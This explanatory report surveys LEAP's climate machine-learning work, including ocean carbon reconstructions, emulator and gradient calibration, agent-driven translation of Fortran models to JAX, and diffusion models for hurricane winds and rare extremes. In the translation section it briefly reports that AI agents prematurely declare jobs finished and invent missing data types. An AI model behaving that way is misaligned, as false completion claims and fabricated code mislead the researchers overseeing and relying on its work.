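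The reconstruction gives an average ocean uptake of 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon a year from 1990 to 2019. Rivers carry carbon into the sea that later escapes to the air, and correcting for this gives an uptake of 2.3 ± 0.5 billion tonnes a year due to human emissions. The 2020 edition of the Global Carbon Budget, an international team's yearly accounting of emissions and sinks, gave the same figure with an uncertainty of ± 0.4 billion tonnes. The reconstruction matched measurements withheld from training modestly better than most other products did.

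An error of 0.5 billion tonnes a year is more than a fifth of the sink. It is also as large as ten years of growth at the rate the team found for the period after 2005, 0.05 billion tonnes a year. Part of the error, such as the river correction, probably changes little over time, so the sink's trend may be known more accurately than its size.

The group uses simulated oceans, from a collection called the Large Ensemble Testbed, to test how well the method does where no ship has been, since measurements kept out of the training can't show this. The researchers take a climate model's complete map of pCO₂, keep only the squares and months in which real ships took measurements, and train the program on those. Then they compare its reconstruction with the whole map. Bennington and colleagues used this test to compare learning the residual with learning pCO₂ directly. The test isolates the error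 caused by gaps in the record, but researchers can learn little from it about processes that the simulated oceans get wrong.

According to LDEO's *fCO2-Residual*, the 2026 version of the product covers 1982 to 2025. The group now uses fugacity (fCO₂), a slightly corrected form of pCO₂. The product comes in two forms, and LDEO recommends the newer one, which is trained on the difference in fCO₂ between sea and air instead of the value for the sea. The two forms mostly agree but differ significantly near the beginning and end of the record.

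The likely reason is that decision trees extrapolate badly. Carbon in the sea rises along with carbon in the air, but a tree's predictions level off beyond the range of its training data. Subtracting the atmospheric value removes most of the rise. The years in which the two forms disagree include the most recent ones, which matter most for judging whether the sink is weakening.

LDEO publishes a second product, LDEO-HPD, which uses XGBoost to correct an ocean model's estimate. Starting from the model lets the product extend back to the late 1950s, before there were enough measurements to work from alone. The two products are only partly independent, although LDEO describes them as independent. Both use the same algorithm to learn from the same database of ship measurements, so neither has measurements from regions that no ship visits.

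More measurements would improve estimates of the ocean carbon sink more than another algorithm would. In a study listed under LEAP's award, researchers used an ocean model to separate the effects of rising carbon dioxide and of climate on the sink. The two effects were about equally large worldwide, but climate dominated the year-to-year changes at any one place, and the researchers concluded that detecting future changes would take better observing systems. NOAA and Columbia have planned one for the Southern Ocean, which has some of the worst gaps in measurements. Robot sailboats will measure carbon there for five years, according to Columbia University's *Galen McKinley* page.

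### Land and ice

Plants lose water through the leaf pores that take in carbon dioxide. Evaporating that water uses up heat, so if a model's plants release too little water, the heat warms the ground and air instead. In a study on NSF's list of papers from LEAP's award, researchers varied 18 land parameters in CESM within the range that observations allow to see how much this matters. The average land temperature differed by 2.2°C between the warmest and coolest versions, largely because of differences in evaporation from soil and plants. The standard deviation across versions was 0.5°C. All the runs had a preindustrial climate, so these figures describe the model's starting point and not its future warming.

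That study measures the problem without using machine learning to fix it. The clearest land example of LEAP's hybrid method concerns the smaller-scale problem of how water carries mud and sand through reeds and other plants. Classical theory balances the sinking of grains against the turbulence that stirs them back up. Plants add a third movement because their stems create lasting fast and slow lanes in the water. If the fast lanes also carry more sediment, the average of speed times concentration differs from the product of the averages, as in the eddy box. Earlier work generally ignored the corresponding effect on momentum in dense vegetation.

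The researchers calculated the sinking and stirring from physical formulas and used machine learning only for the third movement. They found that this movement matters once grains are larger than about a tenth of the size of the smallest swirls in the water. For swirls 0.5 mm across, that threshold is 0.05 mm, the size of coarse silt. The model fitted published measurements well within a certain range of plant density. It applies to a channel with plants in it, and its implications for a climate model's grid box would still have to be worked out.

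Another listed project concerns smoke, a subject Gentine wants LEAP to work on more. Researchers trained a graph neural network, which passes information between linked locations, to forecast hourly fine-particle pollution in California. They used it to estimate total and background pollution, and from these the share due to wildfires. Combining this with simulations of past prescribed fires, which land managers set to burn off fuel, they concluded that March is the best month for such burning in California. Researchers can check the forecast of total pollution against monitor readings, but they can't directly check the split between smoke and background, because no instrument can measure what the air would have been like without the fire. The choice of March is also specific to the state's weather and vegetation.

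River models face a similar problem with new locations. Most of the world's fresh water has too few gauges, so the standard approach is to train one network on many monitored rivers and apply it to unmonitored ones, using facts such as the size and soils of each watershed. A review supported by LEAP's award found that most of this work covers daily predictions in the United States, and that there are few fair comparisons between types of method. Researchers can test a network on American gauges withheld from training, but good results there are weak evidence that it will work on another continent, where predictions may be most needed.

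LEAP has less to show on ice. None of the first nine papers on NSF's list in early 2026 was about glaciers, ice sheets or sea ice, although ice is one of the center's four subjects. Data are part of the difficulty. Satellites map how fast an ice sheet's surface moves, but the friction that slows it is at the bottom, under as much as 4 km of ice. Soft ice on a rough bed can move at the same speed as stiff ice on a slippery one. A network trained on surface speeds could fit them with either combination, and the two may lead to different amounts of sea-level rise.

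### Which of these are in use

The carbon products are furthest along. LDEO updates them every summer when the new ship measurements come out, and anyone can download them. The Global Carbon Budget added LDEO-HPD to its set of observation-based estimates in 2022. A data product is easier to put into use than a model component because it doesn't have to run stably inside a larger model.

The eddy formula and the rescaled network both run in MOM6, and their code is public. NCAR has chosen MOM6 as the ocean component of CESM3, so installing them there should take less work than moving a ClimSim network from E3SM. The obstacle is CESM's usual grid spacing of about 1°. At that resolution, the effect the network predicts vanishes because the model has hardly any eddies left to strengthen. Perezhogin and colleagues found no clear benefit from the network even at 1/2° in NeverWorld2. Century-long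 projections at about 1° would need a different scheme that flattens the ocean's layers directly.

There is no public evidence that the sediment model has been added to CESM's land component or that any agency uses the smoke forecasts to schedule burns.

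## Translating and calibrating model code with AI agents

When modelers add a new component to a climate model, such as the learned eddy scheme of Perezhogin and colleagues, they have to recalibrate the rest of the model. LEAP has helped automate this work with emulators. It now also uses AI agents to rewrite old model code so that modelers can calibrate it with gradients, which indicate whether to raise or lower each parameter.

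### Tuning one number, then forty-five

Suppose a land model has one adjustable number, *θ*, which sets how freely plants release water, and its average evaporation comes out at 3*θ* mm a day. Measurements give 2.4 mm. The squared error is

*E*(*θ*) = (3*θ* − 2.4)²

and the best value is 0.8. In a real model, thousands of lines of code lie between *θ* and the evaporation, so the modeler has to run the model to find this out.

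The oldest method is trial and error. Runs at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give errors of 4.41, 2.25, 0.81, 0.09 and 0.09. The best value must be between 0.7 and 0.9, and a few more runs would narrow it down.

An emulator is a formula or neural network fitted to the results of these runs, and it estimates the result for values nobody has tried. In this example, a parabola through any three of the five errors has its lowest point at exactly 0.8. A real model's error isn't an exact parabola, so modelers check the emulator's best setting by running the model itself.

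The gradient method needs the slope of the error at the current value:

d*E*/d*θ* = 2 × (3*θ* − 2.4) × 3

At 0.5 the slope is −5.4, so the error falls as *θ* rises. If the modeler moves *θ* downhill by 0.05 times the slope, *θ* goes to 0.77. The slope there is −0.54, so the next step takes *θ* to 0.797. Each step removes 90% of the remaining distance. With a factor above about 0.11, each step would overshoot by more than the last.

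Any of these methods works for calibrating one adjustable number. The table shows how many model runs each method needs as more are added.

| Adjustable numbers | Trying five values of each, in all combinations | Fitting a quadratic emulator | One gradient, by nudging each number up and down | One gradient, by automatic differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | About 4.4 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 21 | 10 | About 4.4 |
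| 45 | About 3 × 10³¹ | 1,081 | 90 | About 4.4 |

LEAP measured the 4.4 figure on a translated land model, and other models will differ somewhat. A gradient search also takes many steps, often dozens, which must be done in sequence, while an emulator's training runs can all be done at the same time.

Modelers rarely follow the emulator column exactly. *Autocalibration of the E3SM version 2 atmosphere model using a PCA-based surrogate* (2023) describes 250 ten-year runs that sampled five parameters densely but left out others known to be influential. Researchers working with CESM's atmosphere instead varied 45 parameters in 263 runs. Those are a quarter of the runs needed to fit a full quadratic surface, so an emulator trained on them has to assume that most pairs of parameters hardly interact.

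*A simple emulator that enables interpretation of parameter-output relationships* (Yang, 2024), which lists LEAP among its affiliations, explicitly makes a similar assumption. Its emulator adds up the separate effects of the parameters and of their interactions. It did about as well as neural networks on runs of NCAR's and NASA's atmosphere models, and modelers can also see what each parameter does.

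### Calibrating NASA's model

The emulator study *Using machine learning to generate a GISS ModelE calibrated physics ensemble (CPE)* (Elsaesser, van Lier-Walqui and colleagues, 2025) has come further into use than any other calibration work under LEAP's award. The team varied 45 atmospheric parameters in ModelE, NASA GISS's climate model, and trained a neural network on the resulting runs to predict 36 outputs.

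They then searched with a guided random walk. The computer starts from one setting, makes a small random change and uses the network to predict the outputs. It keeps the change if the fit to observations improves, and sometimes even if the fit gets worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. After many steps, the settings it has visited form a sample of those compatible with the observations. Running ModelE that many times would take too much computing time, but the network predicts the outputs almost instantly.

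The walk produced a set of model versions, which the team calls a calibrated physics ensemble. Their parameters differ widely, but all the versions nearly balance the energy entering and leaving the planet and broadly match the observations. The simulated shallow clouds and Amazon rainfall improved, and the simulated radiation did not get worse. Neither the default settings nor a plain search of evenly spread samples had achieved this. Two of the versions went into CMIP6, the international comparison of climate models.

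Elsaesser and colleagues also found that several parameters that had seemed unimportant were needed to satisfy all the observations at once, so tuning only the five most obvious parameters to save runs may leave out some that matter. Disagreements among satellite products also limit calibration, because they strongly affected the best values for parameters such as the fall speed of cloud ice.

A set of model versions is more useful for projections than a single best one. Versions that simulate today's climate similarly may respond differently to warming, and the spread among them shows how much parameter error affects the projections. But they all use the same equations, so calibration doesn't remove their structural error.

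### Why old Fortran gets in the way

Automatic differentiation computes gradients without nudging any parameters. A program is a long chain of simple operations, and the derivative of each is known. For example, the land model above could compute *a* = 3*θ*, then *b* = *a* − 2.4, then *E* = *b*². The computer runs these steps forward, stores *b*, and then works backward through the derivatives. *E* changes at a rate of 2*b* with respect to *b*, *b* changes at a rate of 1 with respect to *a*, and *a* changes at a rate of 3 with respect to *θ*. Multiplying these rates gives 6*b*, which is −5.4 when *θ* is 0.5, as before. With 45 parameters, one backward pass gives all 45 slopes, which is why the last column of the table doesn't grow.

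The backward pass needs values from the forward run, but Fortran climate models routinely overwrite them, for example by storing the new temperature in the same memory as the old one. Many routines also change shared variables that aren't in their list of inputs, which makes it hard to trace what an output depends on. *Neurosymbolic Translation Pipeline of CLM-ml to JAX* (Lahlou, Kudapa and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides from a CESM meeting, lists three more obstacles: the memory needed to store every step, the chaos of the weather, and equations that mix processes lasting seconds with others lasting years. These three would remain in any programming language.

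JAX, a Python library, removes the first obstacle. JAX code creates new arrays instead of overwriting old ones, and the library derives the backward pass automatically. It also compiles the program for graphics processors, which apply the same operation to thousands of numbers at once. This suits climate models, which repeat the same calculations for every column of air or soil. Neural networks are usually written in Python too, so researchers can train a network inside a JAX model through the model's equations, as Google did with NeuralGCM.

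Specialized tools have for decades been able to generate code that computes gradients from Fortran models, though they restrict how modelers may write the model, and someone has to regenerate and recheck the result whenever the model changes. Most ocean models never acquired such code, according to *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (Koldunov, Danilov and colleagues, 2026). In a newer approach, the compiler works out the derivatives from unmodified source code. Pasteur Labs' *Differentiable Fortran with LFortran and Enzyme* (2026) describes exact gradients from a Fortran program for heat flow. If this works for a full climate model, the argument for translation will depend on graphics processors and on how much easier Python is to read and change.

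Chaos is the more serious limit. In a model with weather, a tiny change in a parameter alters every storm a few weeks later, so the gradient from any single run becomes enormous and doesn't show how the parameter affects the climate. Emulators avoid this because they learn from long averages. Gradients work best for components that don't generate their own weather, such as plants and soil driven by recorded conditions, and LEAP began with those.

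### From one leaf to a canopy

In an early test of the idea, LEAP's director and two colleagues used GPT-4 to translate the leaf photosynthesis code from CESM's land component (Zhou, Hawkins and Gentine, 2024, *Proof-of-concept*). A program split the Fortran into units and sorted them so that each came after the units it relied on. GPT-4 then translated each unit and revised the translation when tests failed.

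The JAX version ran up to 100 times faster on a graphics processor than the Fortran version did on an ordinary processor, but only after people had substantially modified GPT-4's code. On an ordinary processor, JAX was slightly slower than Fortran. The team also fitted one parameter, the maximum rate at which a leaf can fix carbon, to measurements from a ponderosa pine in Oregon. Gradient descent took 10 steps and a plain search took 50 samples. They found nearly the same value, with a somewhat smaller error for gradient descent. If each gradient again took as much computing as 4.4 model runs, the 10 steps took about as much as 44 samples, so gradient descent had little advantage with a single parameter.

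The pipeline mentioned in Columbia Engineering's renewal announcement is the successor to this work. Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine (2026) credit LEAP's grant for it in *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks*. They translated CLM-ml-v2, a plant canopy model with 19,000 lines of Fortran in 102 modules. It divides the canopy into layers (46 in the tests) and calculates the light, wind, photosynthesis and water loss in each, whereas a simpler land model treats all the leaves over a patch of ground as one big leaf. CLM-ml-v2 can run alone for a single site, which makes it much easier to test than CESM's full land component.

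The work proceeds in five phases:

1. An ordinary program, not a language model, maps which modules depend on which. Agents that translate a module before its dependencies tend to invent the missing data types.
2. The researchers set up three shared files: the translation rules, a list of finished and unfinished tasks, and a log of failed attempts. An agent forgets everything between sessions, so without the log the next one would repeat the same mistakes.
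3. Agents write small test programs that run pieces of the original Fortran and save the inputs and outputs.
4. One agent translates a module into JAX, a second feeds it the saved inputs and compares the outputs, and a third repairs it until it passes. A script restarts the agents whenever they stop, because they tend to declare the job finished too early.
5. Other agents assemble the whole canopy, compare it with the Fortran version, and then check the gradients against those obtained by nudging each parameter.

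In the fourth phase, the outputs must match the saved ones to within 0.01%. A module then passes if its typical error stays below 1% on inputs kept out of the tests. The saved tests cover 32 subroutines in 10 modules. The most entangled subroutines can't run alone, so agents can check them only through the behavior of the whole canopy.

Getting correct gradients took 46 agent sessions between 1 April and 8 May 2026 and revealed 48 bugs. The most common kind, with 17 cases, can occur when the code selects between two formulas. JAX differentiates both and multiplies the unused derivative by zero. If the unused formula contains the square root of zero, its derivative is infinite, and zero times infinity is undefined. The agents fixed all 17 on the first try by keeping such numbers slightly above zero.

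Loops that search for the solution of an equation were much harder. Differentiating through every pass of one such loop gave a gradient of about 10¹⁴⁵. The remedy is to ignore the loop and use the equation it solves. If *x* satisfies *F*(*x*, *θ*) = 0, then

d*x*/d*θ* = −(∂*F*/∂*θ*) / (∂*F*/∂*x*)

however the computer found *x*.

The agents fixed 39 of the 48 bugs on the first attempt. For the other nine, a person had to work out what was wrong and restate the task. The team estimates 10 to 15 hours of human oversight, but the sessions behind this estimate cover only the work on gradients. The researchers also had to write the rules and design the tests, and they were already running an earlier version of the pipeline in February.

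### How good the translated canopy is

Lahlou and colleagues ran the JAX and Fortran versions side by side for May 2007 at a walnut orchard with a measurement tower. They compared heat, evaporation, radiation and photosynthesis at 1,488 half-hour steps and judged the versions equivalent. The test did not cover snow, frozen soil or severe drought, so undetected mistakes could most easily remain in the code for those conditions.

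The 1% limit for modules is also loose. If evaporation carries 100 watts per square meter, the limit allows an error of 1 watt per square meter, which would matter in a long simulation. The actual errors may be far smaller, but a climate model needs a stricter test.

The gradients are more accurate than that, agreeing with the nudging method to within 0.01% for the seven parameters that had any effect in the chosen setup. The team checked them on the exchanges of individual leaves because the test code that adds up the whole column's evaporation isn't differentiable.

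The speed gain is smaller than the 24-fold figure the paper reports for 2,048 runs with different parameters. Those runs took 23.4 seconds on a graphics processor and 553 seconds in Fortran. But the paper also puts the Fortran model at about 54 milliseconds per run, and at that rate 2,048 runs would take 111 seconds. That makes the speedup 4.7-fold, which matches the paper's per-run figure. The Fortran runs went one after another, but they are independent, so five processor cores could do them about as fast as the graphics processor. In February the team had expected a 25- to 50-fold gain.

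To test calibration, the researchers ran the model with known values of three parameters, changed the values, and had several methods try to recover them from the output. The best gradient method recovered all three exactly in fewer than 50 evaluations, and a standard method without gradients took about eight times as many. These figures count a gradient as one ordinary run, but it takes more computation, so the actual saving is probably closer to two- or threefold, though it should grow with more parameters. The other gradient method had not recovered the values after 100 steps.

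The test was easy because the team used one site and a single half-hour step, and the target came from the model itself, so a perfect answer existed. Real measurements contain noise, and a model with structural error can't fit them exactly at any setting. Columbia Engineering nevertheless credits the pipeline with "significantly improving the efficiency" of calibration, which it says used to depend on trial and error. The pipeline has made gradient-based calibration possible for one canopy model. In ModelE, an emulator had already replaced trial and error.

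### Translating whole models

In *AI and climate modeling update* (2026), Gavin Schmidt of GISS calls the two LEAP-affiliated translations interesting but limited. He contrasts them with the work of Koldunov and colleagues at Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute, who went further and translated FESOM2, a complete model of the global ocean and sea ice, into JAX. Both teams used Anthropic's Claude models.

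The German team's tests were far stricter. The team compared each routine with a reference version and allowed relative differences of about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹², roughly what rounding produces. They then ran the JAX and Fortran models from 1958 to 2019. The models' average sea surface temperatures differed by 0.004°C, while each model differed from observations by 0.61°C.

The long run was necessary because an earlier version leaked fresh water, and the only sign was a slow drift in salinity over decades. Every routine had passed its own test, so the mistake had to be in how two of them fitted together. A 31-day comparison like the one at the orchard could not reveal such a leak. That limitation matters less for a canopy, which stores little from one month to the next, than for a full land model, whose soils hold carbon for centuries.

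The main gain from translating the ocean model is the gradient. One backward pass computes how a mixing parameter at each of 127,000 points on the map affects the ocean, which would otherwise take a separate run for each point. A step with its gradient takes 4.7 times as much computing as an ordinary step, close to LEAP's figure for the canopy. The translated model isn't dramatically faster than the Fortran version. With grid boxes of about 1°, it simulates 58 years a day on four older graphics processors and 113 on four newer ones, while the Fortran version simulates 88 on four ordinary computing nodes.

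However, the published maps cover only six hours. The backward pass has to store 0.83 gigabytes per half-hour step, so a full year would fill about 15 terabytes unless the computer recalculated most of it. Over long enough simulations, chaos also makes the gradients useless. The team hasn't yet used gradients to calibrate the model against observations.

This still makes it more likely that LEAP's networks can be trained inside a running model. In 2024, Hu and colleagues thought it would be very hard to make a full climate model differentiable. Two years later, agents had helped do this for an ocean model of comparable complexity. They could help do the same for an atmosphere model, although the useful window for training would be much shorter because chaos develops faster in the atmosphere.

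Koldunov and colleagues keep the Fortran model as the authoritative version and treat the JAX code as a copy for experiments. The same arrangement would suit LEAP, because a tuned parameter is a number that NCAR's staff could enter into CESM without installing new code.

NCAR has also begun testing translation. In *Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX*, Linck, Dennis and colleagues (2026) had four language models translate a simple scheme for rain from warm clouds. All four versions matched the Fortran results almost to rounding error, so comparing outputs alone would not have shown that their speeds differed greatly. For a million columns, the fastest was up to 357 times as fast as Fortran on a single core, excluding the time to move data to the graphics processor.

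LEAP's next targets are CESM's current land component and the cloud scheme CLUBB. Its team also wants to connect the canopy model to an atmosphere model written in JAX.

### What practitioners report

On 24 September 2026, LEAP hosted a panel on AI agents in climate research, which Columbia Engineering announced in *The Rise of Agentic AI* (2026). The speakers described their own experience, so their accounts are not test results.

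Stephan Hoyer of Periodic Labs described adding semi-Lagrangian advection, which calculates what the wind brings to a point by tracing where the air came from, to an atmospheric model that his team had spent a few person-years writing. He had estimated that the addition would take a doctoral student three months and might not succeed. According to Columbia Climate School's *Event Recap* (2026), Claude did it in a couple of hours with very little supervision. This is believable, since agents handled a larger job under strict tests in the ocean translation.

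Ignacio Lopez Gomez of Google Research reported that agents had helped to build, in one to two months, a system that forecasts seasonal streamflow in California, the amount of water rivers will carry in the coming months. He also said that it outperforms the forecasts the state uses now, which is harder to judge from an account alone. There are only a few dozen past seasons to test on, and agents can try hundreds of designs in a month, so one of them may fit those seasons by luck. The convincing test is to compare the two sets of forecasts on seasons that were not used to choose the design.

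Sameer Mohammed of Amazon Web Services warned about "silent failures", which nobody notices because the code still runs. His example was a security risk: when code moves to a system that lacks an exact equivalent for every part, the new version may start storing information that the old one didn't. The freshwater leak showed that climate code can fail this way too.

*Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting* (Hanawa, 2026) gives some idea of how often it happens. Hanawa used an agent to adapt a Japanese weather model for graphics processors. The agent kept the Fortran and added instructions to it. The adapted model ran 5.1 times faster in a simulation of a real typhoon. Comparing every number with the original revealed discrepancies in five of 162 pieces of code. These discrepancies would not have caused a crash. In some, a difference in rounding had pushed a value across a threshold, so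 the program took a different branch.

Lopez Gomez argued that agents also make checking easier because they can write the tests, so the work involved is no longer an excuse for leaving them out. This holds for translation, where the old code supplies the right answer. Hoyer pointed out that agents do best on tasks with easily verified answers and much less well where the measure of success is unclear. It is unclear for a new cloud scheme, since nobody has the correct answer to compare it with. LEAP's Kara Lamb gave a talk at the event on using agents to design new cloud schemes.

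Gentine said scientists build intuition through hands-on work, and he worried about how junior researchers will build it if agents do that work. In his own team's project, the bugs that still needed a person mostly required detailed knowledge of how JAX follows a calculation.

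## Generative models for tropical cyclones and rare extremes

Calibration can't make a climate model's grid finer or its runs longer. Grid boxes 100 km wide are too coarse to resolve a hurricane's eyewall, the ring of violent wind around the eye, and a few centuries of simulation may not contain a once-in-1,000-years heat wave. Columbia Engineering says LEAP's teams have used generative AI on both problems, but only the hurricane work has published quantitative results.

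A generative model draws one sample at a time from the range of possible answers. This avoids the averaging that weakened the ClimSim networks, which predict 5 mm of rain when the true amount is either 0 or 10 mm.

### How a diffusion model draws a sample

Most of the research uses diffusion models, the type behind many image generators. Training starts by ruining good examples. If *x*₀ is a clean map of wind speeds, each step adds a little random noise:

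*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + √(*σ*ₜ² − *σ*ₜ₋₁²) *ε*

Here *ε* is a new map of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and *σ*ₜ is the total amount of noise after *t* steps. The map after *t* steps is therefore *x*₀ plus noise of size *σ*ₜ, so the computer can add any level of noise in a single step. At the highest level, the storm is unrecognizable.

The network *D* takes the noisy map and the noise level as input, and training adjusts its weights *θ* so that its output comes close to the clean map. In the form that Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, use, the loss is

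*L*(*θ*) = average of ‖*D*(*x*₀ + *σε*; *σ*) − *x*₀‖²

over many examples, noise levels and random draws. LEAP's version also shrinks the map slightly at each step, but the principle is the same.

This is still a squared error, so the network still returns an average. In the rain example, 0 and 10 mm are equally likely. If the noisy value is 8 and the noise level is 10, the best guess is 5.7, because with so much noise 0 and 10 remain almost equally likely. If the noise level is only 2, the best guess is 9.99.

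To draw a new sample, the computer starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level from *σ* to a slightly smaller *σ*′, again and again:

new *x* = *D* + (*σ*′/*σ*) × (*x* − *D*)

A step from 10 to 9 keeps 90% of the difference between the sample and the network's current guess. Early guesses are vague, but each step moves the sample a little closer to one outcome, and later guesses are based on the updated sample. In the rain example, about half of the random starting values end at 10 mm, the rest end at 0, and almost none end at 5.

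A sample drawn this way could be any storm. To reconstruct a particular one, researchers supply its coarse map *c* as an extra input, both in training and when drawing, so that the network removes noise in a way that fits *c*. LEAP's model also has a dial for the strength of this influence. At each step it estimates the noise with and without the coarse map and combines the two:

noise estimate = *w* × (estimate with *c*) + (1 − *w*) × (estimate without *c*)

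With *w* at 1, the coarse map has its ordinary influence. Larger values exaggerate it.

Observations can guide a generative model's output even if the model wasn't trained on them. At each step, the sampler adjusts the sample slightly to lower a penalty for disagreeing with the observations. *Global kilometre-scale tropical cyclone inner-core vector winds from sparse scalar CYGNSS observations* (2026) applies this method to satellite data that give wind speed, but not direction, at scattered points. Its model, QiFeng, was trained on detailed cyclone simulations and fills in speed and direction on a 1.5 km grid. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it reproduced the storm's lopsided winds from observations that had missed the eye, which a standard formula for symmetric storms can't do. The reference winds in its 366 test cases were also simulated, so the tests don't establish how well it works on real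 storms.

### LEAP's hurricane winds

LEAP's cyclone model, described in *A Generative Super-Resolution Model for Enhancing Tropical Cyclone Wind Field Intensity* (Lockwood, Gori and Gentine, 2024), takes its input from ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather with grid points 0.25° (about 25 km) apart. It uses the wind near the surface, the surface pressure, the rate at which both change across the map, and a mask that separates land from sea. The model is trained to reproduce wind maps from HWind, which merges aircraft, surface and satellite measurements into a much finer map every six hours. The output grid has a spacing of 0.05°, so each coarse value becomes 25 fine ones.

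The data cover 85 North Atlantic storms from roughly a decade starting in 2003. The team used 60% of the data for training, 10% for choosing settings and 30% for testing, and kept each storm within a single group. Otherwise the model could have scored well in testing by reproducing training data from the same hurricane six hours earlier.

ERA5's hurricanes are too weak and too blurry, and the team addressed these problems separately. First, a small network with two hidden layers corrects the wind speeds on the coarse grid. On the test storms, it cut the typical error at a grid point from 4.5 to 3.3 m/s and raised the correlation with HWind from 0.84 to 0.92. Surface pressure was its most useful input, which makes physical sense because a deep low still shows up on a coarse grid even when the winds around it are smeared out. The diffusion model then adds the fine structure and generates 40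 versions of each map to show the range of possibilities.

The highest wind in the reconstructions was 69.3 m/s, 4.4% below HWind's 72.5 m/s, and the average wind was 3.7% too low. HWind's peak winds differ from those in the international storm archive by about 6%, so the measurements are hardly accurate enough to detect a smaller error.

Both figures pool all the test storms, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the examples Lockwood and colleagues show, the model made Hurricane Frances too strong, and Irene and Bill too weak. In storms of category 3 and above, which do most of the damage, its errors were larger than in weaker storms, and its eyewall winds were on average slightly too strong.

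The only simpler method in the comparison is bilinear interpolation, which fills in the fine grid with weighted averages of the neighboring ERA5 values. It performs clearly worse, as expected, because an average can't exceed its largest input, so interpolation can't produce a stronger wind than ERA5 already has. A fairer baseline would be the first network's corrected winds, interpolated in the same way. Without that comparison, it's impossible to tell how much of the gain in peak wind comes from the diffusion model and how much from the much simpler network that runs before it. Lockwood and colleagues leave comparisons with other image-sharpening networks to future research.

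They also chose the three groups so that each covers the same range of intensities. The test therefore measures performance on new storms within that range, not on hurricanes stronger than any in the training data. The team warns that machine learning models of cyclone hazards lose much of their accuracy outside their training data, and that climate change may therefore limit their use. To sharpen the storms in a climate projection, LEAP would also need detailed simulations to train and test on.

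Other groups have tried different inputs. *Tropical Cyclone Wind Field Diagnosis with Image-to-Image Models* (2026) describes two networks that turn a single infrared satellite image into a map of surface winds in under a second. They are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates maps while a second learns to tell them from real ones. The typical error was 6.4 knots (3.3 m/s) for the version that uses real satellite images and 7.2 knots for the one trained on simulated storms. The first figure matches the error of LEAP's first network, but the GANs also receive the storm's intensity, which makes their task easier.

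Models seem to have more trouble with the size of a storm's core than with its peak wind. *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling* (Mardani, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2023) describes a diffusion model that sharpened typhoon Haikui, moving its strongest winds from 75 km from the center in ERA5 to about 50 km. A detailed weather model put them at 25 km. Over a larger set of typhoons, the diffusion model instead made the cores too small. Avantika Gori, a co-author of LEAP's cyclone paper, has since examined hurricanes in two AI weather models. Both tended to make the inner core too large, especially in strong storms, according to Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*. An average wind bias like LEAP's 3.7% wouldn't reveal such an error, but a hurricane with a wider core damages more of the coast and produces a different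 storm surge.

A diffusion model can also underestimate a storm's intensity if the maximum noise level in training is too low. *Downscaling weather forecasts from Low- to High-Resolution with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a test on Hurricane Idalia in which a model with a maximum noise level of 80 missed the lowest pressures and the strongest winds. To fix this, the team trained the model further at high noise, with a maximum of 100,000. The first steps of generation determine the large features of a map, so if a trace of the original storm remains at the highest noise level used in training, the network never learns to generate a deep storm without that trace.

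### Why a 1,000-year event takes 100,000 years

Sharpening a storm doesn't tell an engineer how often it will come. The direct way to find out is to simulate many years and count. If an event has probability *p* in any one year, *n* independent years contain *np* events on average, and the count typically varies by √[*np*(1 − *p*)], which is close to √(*np*) when *p* is small. Dividing by the average gives

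relative error ≈ 1/√(*np*)

For a 1-in-1,000-year heat wave, 1,000 simulated years give an error of 100% and have a 37% chance of containing no such heat wave. The error falls to 32% with 10,000 years and to 10% with 100,000. The embedded-cloud version of E3SM ran at 9.9 simulated years a day on one machine in Hu and colleagues' tests. At that speed, simulating 100,000 years would take almost 28 years. A study of changes in a warmer climate would need a second run of the same length.

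No published LEAP experiment appears to estimate how often such an event occurs, so the evidence on whether generative AI can help comes from other groups.

### Getting there with fewer runs

The simplest shortcut is to replace the physical model with a fast emulator and count the events in a very long run. Berkeley Lab's *Using machine learning based weather model emulators to quantify weather extremes* describes this approach with Ai2's ACE2 emulator. The researchers fitted extreme-value statistics, a family of curves for the tails of distributions, to a large set of ACE2 runs and found they could estimate very extreme rain and temperature with small statistical uncertainty. But that uncertainty includes only random sampling error. If the emulator produces a certain heat wave twice as often as the real climate does, a longer run will reduce the statistical uncertainty without correcting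 the error.

Guided sampling spends the computing time on the event itself. *Climate in a Bottle* (Brenowitz, Ge and colleagues, 2025) introduced cBottle, a diffusion model from NVIDIA that draws a complete state of the global atmosphere for a given date and pattern of sea temperatures. A second network estimates where the state contains a tropical cyclone, and its gradient can push the sample toward, say, a cyclone at Miami:

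d*x*/d*σ* = (*x* − *D*)/*σ* + *γ*∇*L*

The first term is the ordinary noise-removing step. In the second, *L* is now the penalty for having no cyclone at Miami, ∇*L* is the direction in which that penalty grows fastest, and *γ* sets how strongly the term pushes the sample. Because *σ* falls during sampling, the sample moves opposite to ∇*L*, toward a cyclone. Manshausen and colleagues apply the push only while *σ* is between 15 and 20, when cyclones take shape in this model.

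Counting guided samples would wildly exaggerate the risk, so each one needs a weight:

*p* ≈ (1/*K*) Σᵢ *I*(*x*ᵢ) × [unguided probability of *x*ᵢ / guided probability of *x*ᵢ]

*K* is the number of samples, and *I* is 1 if the sample contains the cyclone and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose guidance raises the share of samples with a cyclone from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Each sample with a cyclone then has a weight of about 0.002, so the average is still 0.001. If all these weights were equal, 100 guided samples would give the same 10% error as 100,000 unguided ones.

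In practice, the weights vary, and a few very large ones can dominate the sum, which makes the gain smaller than in this example. Even so, Manshausen and colleagues estimated the probability of a cyclone with a smaller standard error than plain sampling. They note that these are the trained model's probabilities, which may differ from the real ones.

*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) instead works with a population of partly denoised samples, copying the promising ones and dropping others as the noise is removed. The team applied the method to extreme heat in the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave, using an emulator of a German climate model. For reference, they drew about 10 million samples without steering. At the highest threshold, only 2 of 16 runs without steering produced any examples. But the reference samples came from the same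 emulator, so they can confirm only that the method finds the emulator's own extremes.

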